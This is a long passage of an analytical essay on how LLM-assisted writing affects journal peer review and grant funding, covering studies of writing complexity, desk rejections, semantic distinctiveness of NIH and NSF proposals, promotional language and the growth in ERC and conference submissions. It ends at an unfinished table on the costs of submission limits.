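Published work shows a similar pattern. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 health informatics papers and found that LLM-assisted ones more often had a first author based outside the English-speaking world. They also warn that unequal access to the best tools could give new advantages to researchers who already have more resources.

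Before LLMs, polished prose was also a worse signal of quality for second-language authors. If 50% of their strong papers were polished, compared with 80% of other authors' strong papers, an editor who relied on polish would miss 50 of every 100 strong papers by second-language authors and 20 of every 100 by others. An LLM that raises both rates to 95% nearly eliminates this unfairness, but also most of the information that polish gave about a paper's quality.

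It is less clear that LLMs help these authors get papers accepted. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points above that of other teams, and the gap was just as large for those that used more AI. Topic, theory and methods may explain much of the gap, in which case better English could not have closed it. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI use was associated with more rejections, but not for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries.

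The type of help may also be to blame. The appendix to *More Versus Better* shows that a fully AI-written abstract was about one standard deviation harder to read than the same author's unaided work. A second-language author would probably do better to ask an LLM for short, plain sentences than for text that sounds academic.

LLM-assisted writing could still fail to level the field if reviewers start treating polish as a warning sign, or if they rely on an author's reputation and institution instead, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear.

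### The reversal in writing complexity

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether complex writing still went with good research. They calculated a writing-complexity score for each abstract of at least 100 words:

1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers in all three repositories.

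They found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so they could use about 28,000 reviewer ratings instead of publication. The pattern also held for syllables per word, participial clauses (such as "revealing a new mechanism") and promotional words. It was much weaker for sentence length, so the effect comes mainly from vocabulary.

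The reversal is far too small to help anyone judge a single paper. A ten-point rise in complexity means about ten more words per sentence, or one more syllable in every eight or nine words. With controls for field and month, the arXiv coefficients imply that this rise is associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in a human-written paper's chance of publication, and a similar decrease for an LLM-assisted paper. At ICLR, it is associated with scores about 0.05 higher for human-written papers and 0.03 lower for LLM-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. Effects this small are weak support for Kusumegi and colleagues' conclusion that complex LLM language "often disguises weak scientific contributions".

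Even before LLMs, complex prose may not have been a reliable sign of quality. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*. Up to 2023, papers that were easier to read had slightly better chances of acceptance. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers favoured somewhat harder prose with a professional tone and short sentences, and writing style was more strongly associated with acceptance. Jung and colleagues did not separate LLM-assisted papers from the rest, so their results don't directly contradict the reversal. But they suggest that the prose reviewers reward changes within a few years, even at a single conference.

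### Why LLM-assisted papers might do worse

Authors choose whether to use an LLM, and those who rely on one heavily might have written weaker papers anyway. The submissions to *Organization Science* allow a test of this. Since ChatGPT's release, their fate has varied with the AI score of the abstract as follows:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
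| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| 70% or more | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the difference. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to reviewers, 46 had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, probably because they were still under review. This doesn't affect the desk rejection figures.

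The appendix to *More Versus Better* reports that, among first authors with at least two submissions, fully AI-written abstracts were associated with a desk-rejection rate 25 percentage points higher than human-written ones. Between papers by the same author, the difference shrank to 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 17 points higher. Most of the association therefore seems to come from which authors use AI heavily, but the interval is wide enough that heavy AI use could still make a given author's papers noticeably worse.

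Self-selection weakens the claim that LLMs damage research, but the association can still be useful for prediction. In the bottom row of the Bayes table, weak authors use LLMs more, so LLM style is a mild warning sign. This applies only to heavy use, since submissions with AI scores of 15% to 30% did at least as well as those with lower scores.

The publication window is another weakness of the *Science* study. A preprint from January 2024 had less than six months to appear in a journal, and many good papers take longer. LLM use was also rising, so LLM-assisted preprints were newer on average and had less time. Controlling for field and month of posting cut the difference between the two complexity slopes by about two-thirds on arXiv and about a third in the other repositories. Some of the reversal remains, and the ICLR test uses reviewer ratings, so the window doesn't affect it. But *An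 ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews were themselves AI-assisted, so those ratings are not purely human judgements.

Detection also biases the sample because it mostly misses heavily edited LLM text. The LLM-assisted group will therefore contain too many people who pasted in the output unedited. LLMs favour long words, so a high complexity score within this group may simply identify unedited abstracts. Authors who don't edit the output may well be careless in their research too, which could produce the reversal even if LLMs had no effect on quality.

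Reviewers may also recognise the style and mark it down. Gartenberg and colleagues think their editors mostly didn't recognise it and were reacting to the quality of the work, but they couldn't check this. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 pairs of papers, one by a person and one by an LLM, without knowing which was which. The pairs were those in which AI reviewers had most favoured the LLM's paper. The participants preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the LLM paper in 33%. A label can't explain this preference, but differences in content or style could.

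### Evidence from published papers and newer systems

LLM-assisted writing looks better in studies of papers that have already passed review. Feng and colleagues found no consistent citation advantage or disadvantage for LLM-assisted papers over fixed periods after publication, and these papers appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) cites McCreery and Naser's study of 1.17 million engineering papers, which found an association between LLM-assisted writing and higher citations. Both results are consistent with the desk rejections at *Organization Science*, because editors had already removed many of the weakest papers before they could enter these studies, leaving papers by authors who used LLMs well.

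The models have also improved greatly since June 2024, when the *Science* data end. A current model can write plainly if an author asks it to, so long words will probably become a poorer sign of LLM use. But better prose doesn't guarantee a better paper. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers scored 140 papers produced entirely by an automated research system. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two had an average score that reached the acceptance threshold. Another 14 papers reached it with a single review.

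Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons with recent human preprints, these studies scored higher for experimental rigour and for how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower for novelty and significance. If this pattern becomes common, the typical weak paper with polished prose will be sound but unimportant, and reviewers who look only for errors will approve it.

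### Wider reading as a signal

A well-chosen bibliography has long suggested that an author knows the field, and LLMs are changing this signal too. After adopting them, authors in the *Science* study cited 11.9% more books, and their references were 0.38 years newer and slightly less cited on average. Readers' behaviour changed similarly after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users opened books on arXiv 26.3% more often and read slightly newer work.

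These results count against the fear that LLMs would send everyone to the same famous papers. The shift towards newer references mostly held up in further checks that compared papers by the same authors, but the increase in books was mostly not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues also found longer and more varied reference lists in LLM-assisted papers, but they caution that finding more papers isn't the same as choosing the right ones. An author who has read more widely should write a better paper, but a long reference list no longer shows that the author has done that reading.

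### What to stop and start treating as evidence

Readers have a reason to ignore polish even where it still carries some information. In the model that Bichler and Gopal propose, authors divide their effort between substance, x, and presentation, y. Reviewers endorse a paper with this probability:

e × (π₀ + sₓ · x + sᵧ · y)

Here e is the amount of expert assessment the journal provides, π₀ is a baseline, and sₓ and sᵧ are the weights reviewers give to substance and presentation. Expert review encourages more substantive work than automated checks alone only if sᵧ is small enough relative to sₓ. This limit on sᵧ falls as presentation takes less effort, because polishing a paper becomes an easier way to get it accepted than improving the research. A journal can therefore start to reward polishing over better research even if its reviewers behave as before.

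Reviewers may not stop rewarding good presentation on their own. If more capable authors also present their work better, presentation helps reviewers predict quality. Bichler and Gopal find that a firm commitment to ignore it sacrifices some accuracy but becomes more valuable as polished prose gets easier to produce. Their argument is theoretical and they don't test it with their data, but the policy is easy to try.

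In practice, a reader should stop giving credit for:

- fluent, error-free English, and stop deducting marks for clumsy English that doesn't obscure the meaning
- technical vocabulary and a confident tone
- a tidy structure with every expected section
- a long or up-to-date reference list.

LLM style should not decide how an individual paper is judged either. At *Organization Science*, editors judged 144 of the 473 submissions with the most AI text good enough to send to reviewers.

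The reader should focus on claims that could turn out to be false. They can start by writing one sentence, without the abstract's wording, on what the paper establishes and who would act differently because of it. If that sentence is hard to write, the paper may contribute little, however smoothly it reads. The reader can then find the result the conclusion depends on, check that the reported numbers support it, and open the two or three references most important to the argument to see whether they contain what the paper attributes to them.

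Even careful reading can fail to distinguish a flawed paper from a sound one. In the experiment with AI agents, referees who worked from the text alone flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When a conclusion depends on an analysis that the text only describes, the reader needs to see the data or code, or ask the authors a specific question.

Organisers can build these habits into the review form. Bichler and Gopal recommend forms that put the contribution first, so that reviewers judge it separately from the presentation. Reviewers can comment on the writing in a separate box, to guide revision without affecting the score. A journal can still require clear prose before publication, since clear prose helps readers whoever wrote it.

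## Judging what LLM drafting does to a grant proposal

Text that takes little effort to write could mislead a grant panel more easily than a journal, because the panel has no results to check. The largest study of LLM use in proposals is by Qian and colleagues (*PNAS*, August 2026). Two large US research universities gave them about 1,600 confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, and about 4,100 to NIH. These include rejected proposals, which outsiders rarely get to study. The researchers added the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards. The proposals and awards had requested or actual start dates from 2021 to 2025.

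The share of LLM text in a grant abstract (α) can be estimated from the abstract's vocabulary. Among grants starting in 2023 or later, the distribution of α peaks near zero and again at around 10–15%, which is one or two sentences in a ten-sentence abstract. In all four datasets, abstracts with more LLM text scored higher for writing complexity, so LLMs were probably not making proposals easier to read.

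### Measuring distance from recent awards

Qian and colleagues wanted to know whether LLM-assisted proposals resemble what an agency already funds. They used an AI model for scientific texts, SPECTER2, to turn each abstract into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Abstracts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. For each abstract i, the researchers averaged its distance from all N abstracts that the same agency had funded the year before:

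D(i) = (1/N) · Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

The distance between two abstracts is 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers ranked the average distances within each agency and year from 0 to 100, and a proposal's rank is its semantic distinctiveness. A proposal at 70 is farther from last year's awards than 70% of its competitors are.

The score depends on an abstract's subject and emphasis, which are only loosely related to originality. A completely new theory of how tumours spread would score low because its abstract would resemble those of hundreds of ordinary cancer grants, while a routine survey of an obscure beetle could score very high.

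### Comparing investigators with themselves

Because heavy LLM users may differ from other applicants, the regression gives every investigator their own baseline:

outcome = β · α + δ · log(funding) + year + field + investigator

Suppose one biologist works on a crowded topic and submits proposals at the 30th and 26th percentiles of distinctiveness. Another works on a rare topic and submits proposals at the 80th and 76th. If each used an LLM more for the second proposal, the regression measures a four-point drop for both and does not use the 50-point gap between them.

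Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α was associated with a fall in distinctiveness of about 5 points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. At NIH, it was also associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers from funded projects, but not with a detectable increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At NSF, the researchers detected no link with funding or papers.

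The gap between those percentiles differs across datasets, so the next table gives the change for a ten-point rise in α, for example from 5% to 15%, with 95% intervals. I calculated these figures from the study's published coefficients, and the figures for papers are approximate.

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of submissions (percentile points) | −1.2 (−2.1 to −0.3) | −2.3 (−3.0 to −1.7) |
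| Distinctiveness of awards (percentile points) | −1.8 (−2.1 to −1.5) | −2.4 (−2.7 to −2.0) |
| Probability of funding (percentage points) | +0.2 (−1.6 to +2.1) | +1.9 (+0.9 to +2.9) |
| Papers | −0.2% (−1.1% to +0.7%) | +2.8% (+1.4% to +4.1%) |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +0.2% (−0.3% to +0.6%) | +0.6% (−0.2% to +1.4%) |

The study has decisions on only 816 NSF proposals from these years, and its interval for NSF funding includes the NIH estimate, so the advantage at NSF could be as large as the one at NIH. The evidence that the agencies differ is much stronger for papers than for funding.

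The NIH gains appear only when the researchers compare investigators with themselves. Without that comparison, α had no clear association with funding, and awards with more LLM text led to fewer papers, or to about the same number once the researchers adjusted for year and field. People with weaker records may rely more on LLMs, which would hide a benefit to each of them. But comparing investigators with themselves depends on people who appear more than once. Only 24% of the NSF award-holders and 21% of the NIH ones did, and someone with a single award adds almost no information about α to the regression. Many grants also have several investigators, so α may change between two proposals because a different colleague wrote the abstract.

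It is too early to conclude that LLM-assisted projects produce fewer important results. The data on papers cover only the first year or two of each grant, and some of those papers probably report work that began before the money arrived. Output usually peaks two to four years after a grant starts.

All these estimates also come from abstracts, so an applicant who wrote the abstract by hand would count as a non-user even if an LLM wrote the rest of a 9,000-word proposal.

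### Why LLM-assisted proposals resemble recent awards

LLMs learn from past papers and grants, so they may pull applicants towards familiar ideas. They might also just make every abstract sound alike. To test the second possibility, Qian and colleagues had an LLM reduce 6,000 abstracts from 2021 to bullet points and expand them again. The abstracts' average distance from the previous year's awards barely changed, which is good evidence that style alone doesn't explain the result.

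However, the test has two gaps. First, the researchers compared the rewritten abstracts with human-written awards from 2020. A 2025 proposal is compared with awards from 2024, many of them LLM-assisted, and a shared style could make the proposal more similar to those awards. Second, the prompt asked the LLM to keep the content, whereas a real applicant may ask it to make a project fit the call. The LLM might then move the medical benefits to the first sentence and drop an odd side question, making the abstract more similar to recent awards even if the planned experiments stayed the same.

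The study also found that proposals with more LLM text were no farther than other proposals from the investigator's own submissions of the previous two years, which fits this explanation. Investigators seem to have kept their usual topics but described them in terms closer to what the agency had funded.

LLMs can produce unusual ideas when asked. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) cites one study in which 79 reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, and another in which 43 participants found the AI ideas harder to carry out. The evidence is mixed on whether AI help makes people's work more alike. An earlier experiment found that stories by writers with AI suggestions resembled one another more than stories by writers without them. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI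 Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified repeat of that experiment. It used 97 stories and found no such effect, so how people use the LLM probably matters a lot.

Investigators may also use LLMs more on safe projects. A researcher might have an LLM draft a routine follow-on grant in an afternoon, then spend a month writing a risky proposal by hand. The follow-on grant would be closer to earlier awards, more likely to win at NIH and quicker to produce papers, but no more likely to produce a famous one. The whole NIH pattern could therefore arise even if using the LLM had no effect. Comparing investigators with their own baselines can't remove this problem, because the same person may use LLMs on some projects and not others. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as correlations.

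A more favourable possibility is that LLMs help applicants show how well their work fits the agency's aims. This could explain the higher success at NIH, but the more complex prose counts against that explanation. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), using earlier data from other applicants, also found little or no relation between a proposal's reading score and funding.

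I think the choice of safe projects probably explains a good part of the NIH results. It explains the NSF results less well, since LLM-assisted awards there were also closer to earlier awards but didn't produce more papers. NIH reviewers may reward incremental, workable projects more, but Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team can only speculate. A funder could settle much of this by offering LLM help to a random half of the applicants who want it and comparing the two groups' proposals.

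There is also some doubt about whether α measures the right thing. The results held in most of the study's checks, including removing promotional words and AI-related terms. But when the researchers rebuilt α with text from a Gemini model, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest, plausibly, that Gemini's text was a poor match for the ChatGPT text most applicants used at the time.

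The headline of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) overstates the findings of the study it reports. It treats a correlation as a cause and distinctiveness as originality. The study ranks proposals against others from the same year, so the average rank is about 50 every year and can't show whether proposals as a whole have become more alike since ChatGPT. The estimated shift for a single proposal is small, such as from the 50th percentile to about the 45th.

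### What funded abstracts can't show

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, a short report by M. Z. Naser from September 2026, covers more funders and a longer period. Naser counted 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026:

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After | Rise | Lower bound on heavy LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
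| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | 52% | 4.0–8.4% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | 27% | 1.4–3.7% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | 54% | 2.8–6.8% |

For the last column, Naser found the marker rates that only 5% or 1% of each funder's abstracts exceeded before ChatGPT, then calculated how much that share grew afterwards. If 13.4% of abstracts now exceed a rate that 5% used to, the excess is 8.4 percentage points. The excess is a lower bound only if human writing would otherwise have stayed the same, and some of these words may have been spreading anyway.

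Sentence length hardly changed at any of the three funders, so the greater complexity that Qian and colleagues found probably comes from longer words, as it does in papers. At NSF and UKRI, complexity increased most in applied technology and related fields, and least in areas such as the environmental sciences and, at UKRI, the humanities.

In the most recent quarters, marker rates have fallen well below their peaks at NSF and UKRI but have kept rising at NIH. Applicants may be using LLMs less, using newer models that favour different words, or deleting the words that readers now associate with LLMs. Some recent awards may also be missing from the data. A funder can't conclude from the fall alone that LLM use is declining.

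Naser's data can't show whether LLMs help applicants win, because they contain no rejected proposals. Suppose that 12% of a funder's awards show heavy LLM use and that it funds 20% of all applications. The advantage depends entirely on how many applications used LLMs heavily:

| Share of applications with heavy LLM use | Their success rate | Success rate of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30% | 19% |
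| 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 12% | 22% |

The published awards would look identical in all three cases, so only the funder, or a university with its own records, can tell the cases apart. Funded abstracts also can't show whether the unusual ideas disappeared before submission or the panel rejected them.

### Promotional language

Applicants used words like "groundbreaking" and "unique" long before ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues counted how often 139 promotional words appeared in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and in 3,210 proposals to NIH and NSF from one US university. A typical proposal had about one promotional word in every hundred. At the foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the fewest such words to 21% for those with the most, after adjustment for the applicant's record and other factors.

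A second paper by Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, found much the same for biomedical applications. Each extra percentage point of promotional words, which doubles the usual amount, multiplied the odds of funding by about 1.5. The applications seem to come largely from the same data, so the paper isn't independent confirmation.

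The raw differences in promotional language between funded and unfunded applications are tiny. At Novo Nordisk, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications and 0.98% of unfunded ones, a difference of about one word in a 2,800-word proposal. At NIH, the difference was three or four words in about 8,500. These few words probably didn't win many grants by themselves. The difference may instead arise because confident applicants with good projects write more enthusiastically.

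Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. At Novo Nordisk, promotional words predicted funding but this measure had no significant association with it, which should worry a funder that wants new ideas.

The researchers also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "unique" with "specific", and had software rate how positive the text sounded. The rating fell for most proposals. No human reviewer read the altered versions, so the experiment doesn't show that promotional words affect funding decisions.

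LLMs now add promotional language even when no one asks for it. Qian and colleagues list "crucial", "comprehensive", "innovative" and "pivotal" among the words most typical of LLM-rewritten abstracts, and all four are on the list of promotional words. The earlier link between promotional language and novelty came almost entirely from applicants who chose the words themselves. Panels have little reason to expect that link to hold, and they can safely ignore these adjectives.

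### Experiments with LLM-drafted plans

A few experiments have tested LLM-drafted research plans directly. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM plans for eight projects. Experts supplied each project's title, background and goal. A researcher working on the topic and three LLMs from mid-2025 then each wrote a one-page plan. Four senior physicists, all co-authors of the study, scored the 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

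The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the LLM plans 3.51. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, usually when the researcher had written a detailed one, and the LLMs did better where the human plan was weak. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the LLMs' advantage over it. The size of that correlation partly reflects how the advantage is calculated. Because the human score is subtracted, the correlation would be strongly negative even if all the LLM plans had received the same score.

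LLM plans scored lowest on feasibility. Reviewers associated them with round-number timelines, irrelevant tools and a lack of citations, and human plans with a narrow scope, specific papers and inside knowledge of the field. Reviewers could not reliably identify the author from these clues, recognising 79% of the LLM plans and 72% of the human ones. But a realistic timeline and a manageable scope are worth rewarding whoever wrote the plan.

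In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied 35 student teams, some of which worked with an AI. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' one-page proposals, and a week of revision improved both. This is weak evidence about the AI's effect, because the two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

Neither experiment used full-length proposals, and Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the idea the same across all versions. The results show that an LLM can turn a given idea into a plan that reviewers find about as good as a researcher's. A competent-looking plan is therefore poor evidence that the applicant has thought the project through. Gu and Krenn tested ideas instead. They asked more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found over 4,400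 suggestions. All the suggestions were AI-generated, so the ratings can't show how they compare with the leaders' own ideas.

### What to check when looking for unusual ideas

A panel that wants unusual ideas should first cut the parts of the form that an LLM can fill in without knowing anything about the project. In *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, the head of a laboratory at Georgia Tech describes asking Gemini for the knowledge-transfer section of a European fellowship application. One prompt about an imaginary applicant produced a usable draft. Such sections take up reviewers' time and no longer help them tell candidates apart.

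For the research itself, reviewers could answer these questions in their own words:

- Which funded project is most similar to this one, and what would this one find out that the other couldn't?
- What does the applicant believe that most specialists doubt or have overlooked?
- What is the earliest result that would show the idea is wrong, and what would the applicant do then?
- Which details of the plan depend on this particular idea, and are they correct?

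Someone who knows the subject has to answer the last question, because an LLM can also invent plausible details. Checking two or three of these details usually shows whether the applicant understands the work.

Panels should also judge feasibility carefully. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a project on AI-driven news in a language with few speakers to a similar project in English. The English project already has data, accepted measures and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, nobody will collect the data for the smaller language. Reviewers should therefore distinguish a plan that can't work from one that first needs a year of groundwork.

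Averaging the scores can hide this distinction. Suppose an unusual project gets 5 for novelty and 2.5 for feasibility, and a familiar one gets 3.5 and 4.5. The familiar project wins with an average of 4 to 3.75. A funder could instead set a minimum for feasibility, say 2.5, and reserve some awards for the most novel projects that meet it. The unusual project would then win one of those awards. This is a choice about how much risk to take, and the funder should make it before the panel meets.

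A funder can also use semantic distinctiveness to check its own process, since it holds the rejected proposals that Qian and colleagues had to obtain from universities. If the average score is 50 for all applications and 40 for the winners, the panel is selecting familiar subjects. To see whether the pool is narrowing, the funder should compare the unranked distances with those from before 2022. It shouldn't use the score to choose individual projects, because applicants would soon learn to make ordinary work sound unusual.

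## Working out the reviewing load and limiting submissions

Reviewers can check a proposal's plan or a paper's main result only if they have the time. An organiser can work out beforehand roughly how many reviewers that will take:

reviewers needed = submissions × reviews per submission ÷ reviews per reviewer

If the number of reviewers is fixed, the same calculation gives the number of reviews each must do. The ERC has 28 panels of 11 to 17 members. At an average of 14 per panel, that makes 392 reviewers.

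| | Submissions | Reviews each | Total reviews | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants 2026, first step | 4,807 | 3 | 14,421 | 392 | 37 |
| ERC Starting Grants 2027, first step | 7,710 | 3 | 23,130 | 392 | 59 |
| TMLR, 2024 | 1,800 | 3 | 5,400 | 2,026 | 2.7 |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 4 | 95,672 | 19,134 | 5 |

The ERC rows assume three readers per proposal and panels of the same size in both years. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. Its row uses the reviewer numbers and the rate of about 150 submissions a month from *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), and ignores desk rejections. For ICML, the number of reviewers needed is calculated from assumed numbers of reviews per paper and per reviewer.

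If reading five pages and a CV takes an hour, an ERC panel member's first reading grows from about 37 hours to 59. The panel member who spoke to Science|Business had 20 to 25 proposals. To keep every member at 25 proposals, the ERC would need about 925 panel members. An organiser should calculate the load separately for each field, since a call can have plenty of reviewers overall but far too few in one subject.

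### Why ERC applications rose by 60%

Applications for Starting Grants were already increasing before the latest call. The ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports a rise of 22.4% for the 2026 call, after 13% for the previous one. Applications rose by 60.4% for the 2027 call, according to ERC figures in The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Meanwhile, Daily Baltic reports that the budget fell from €705 million to €594 million and the number of grants from 421 to 373.

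The success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, mostly because there were more applications. If the number of grants had stayed at 421 instead of falling to 373, the rate would still have dropped to 5.5%. The fall in grants alone would have lowered it to 7.8%.

The ERC also changed who could apply. Previously, applicants had to be two to seven years past their PhD, but the 2027 call accepted anyone within ten years of theirs, which doubled the window from five years to ten. If researchers in the added years had applied at the same rate as the others, applications would have doubled, so the wider window could explain the whole rise. But few people have a competitive record in the first two years after a PhD, and the older group could already apply for Consolidator Grants, the ERC's mid-career scheme. Ufuk Avrupa's *ERC 2027 StG* (2026) notes that the two schemes now partly overlap. Some of the new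 applicants may have moved from the Consolidator call.

The ERC's other schemes give a rough idea of how many Starting Grant applications there would have been without the wider window. The ERC (2026) counted 3,458 proposals for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, up 3.9% from the year before and 37% from 2024. Consolidator applications fell slightly in 2026, while those for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, rose by 34%. If Starting Grant applications had grown at the Advanced rate, there would have been about 5,000, and the wider window would account for about 94% of the increase. At the Synergy rate, there would have been about 6,440, and the window would account for 44%. These schemes attract different people, so the true share could lie outside this range.

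LLMs and tight budgets elsewhere must account for the rest of the increase. Applicants to all four schemes could use LLMs, so the flat figures for Advanced and Consolidator Grants are evidence that easier writing alone is not driving demand. As for budgets, the ERC reported 169 applicants based in the United States for the 2026 call, up from 116. The additional 53 made up 6% of that year's increase. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, also mentions more applications from outside the EU. Researchers inside Europe may be short of national funding too, since the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships drew a record 21,627 applications in 2026.

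The ERC knows when every applicant finished their PhD, so it could answer much of this question by comparing how many applicants in each call were two to seven years past the PhD. If that number rose by 20%, most of the rest of the increase came from the wider eligibility window.

More applications don't necessarily mean worse ones. The German commentary *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026) points out that the effort of applying may have put off excellent researchers as well as weak ones. If LLMs lead those excellent researchers to apply, panels will have better proposals to choose from, provided they have time to identify them.

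### Growth at conferences and journals

Machine-learning conferences have grown much faster than the ERC. *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) reports that from 2017 to 2025, submissions rose from 3,240 to 21,575 at NeurIPS, from 1,676 to 12,107 at ICML and from 490 to 11,672 at ICLR. Average annual growth was about 27%, 28% and 49% respectively. ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total and a rise well above its earlier trend. The field's popularity probably explains much of the long rise, but it explains the sudden near-doubling less convincingly.

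Growth in other fields is slower. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, cite evidence that the number of published papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university faculty. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) puts the growth in published papers between 2016 and 2022 at about 47%. Submissions may be growing faster than publications. Hahnel, in *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, used figures from Elsevier, the largest publisher, to estimate that submissions rose by 600,000, or about 17%, in one year. The estimate assumes that Elsevier is typical, and a paper that three journals reject counts as at least three submissions.

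Reviewers have also become harder to recruit. Bergstrom and Gross cite studies from several fields in which researchers declined more invitations than before, and one study that found no such change. An editor who needs two reviews must invite four people if half accept and ten if a fifth do. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) mentions a primary-care journal whose editor contacts up to 45 people to get the reviews for a paper. If a paper needs two reviews and the editor has to contact 45 people, fewer than one in twenty agrees.

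### How overload can feed on itself

Bergstrom and Gross argue that overload attracts more submissions. They adapted a model that economists built for grant competitions. In it, authors have a rough idea of how good their paper is, and they submit when

value of acceptance × chance of acceptance ≥ cost of submitting

Suppose an author values acceptance at ten weeks of work and submitting takes one week. The author should then submit any paper with at least a 10% chance of acceptance. If careful reviewers accept 80% of strong papers and 5% of weak ones, authors won't submit weak papers. If tired reviewers accept 65% of strong papers and 15% of weak ones, authors will submit the weak ones too. An LLM that cuts the time it takes to submit to two working days lowers the threshold to 4%, which makes weak papers worth submitting even to careful reviewers.

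The loop has three steps, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. More submissions exhaust the pool of good reviewers. The studies of declined invitations support this fairly well, although people may also decline because reviewing brings them less than it used to. Preprints, for example, have removed the privilege of seeing new work early.
2. Reviews become less accurate, because editors overwork their best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones. This is plausible, and the editor of the primary-care journal did complain that many reviews were brief, but a brief review isn't necessarily a wrong one. Bergstrom and Gross assume this step in their model and don't measure it.
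3. Less accurate reviews lead more authors to try their luck. This follows mathematically from the model's assumptions. Whether real authors notice that reviewing has become noisier, and act on it, is a separate question that the model can't answer.

Resubmission makes the problem worse. An author with a 5% chance at each of ten similar journals has about a 40% chance of being accepted by at least one, if the decisions are independent. At 15% each, the chance is about 80%. Every attempt uses two or three more reviews, and authors learn little from noisy rejections about whether to stop.

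Bergstrom and Gross also show that a temporary surge in submissions can have lasting effects, because the noisy reviews it produces keep attracting submissions after its cause is gone. They think a complete breakdown, in which everyone submits everything, is unlikely. Part of the reason may be that crowding lowers the average chance of success, which discourages people from submitting.

Liu and Tan are more pessimistic. They extended the model to AI and found that as writing gets easier, submissions rise gradually at first, then jump until nearly every author submits. In their example, the jump comes when 70% of authors use AI writing tools. They chose the model's settings rather than fitting them to data, so the 70% isn't a forecast. A popular field and better research agents could also explain ICML's doubling, so it may not be such a jump.

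They also conclude that adding reviewers can't reverse a collapse. That result is partly due to their model, which uses a single number for how many papers the reviewers can handle and how many the venue accepts. Adding reviewers therefore also increases acceptances, which attracts weak papers. A conference can recruit more reviewers without accepting more papers.

### Who pays for each kind of limit

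| Limit | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
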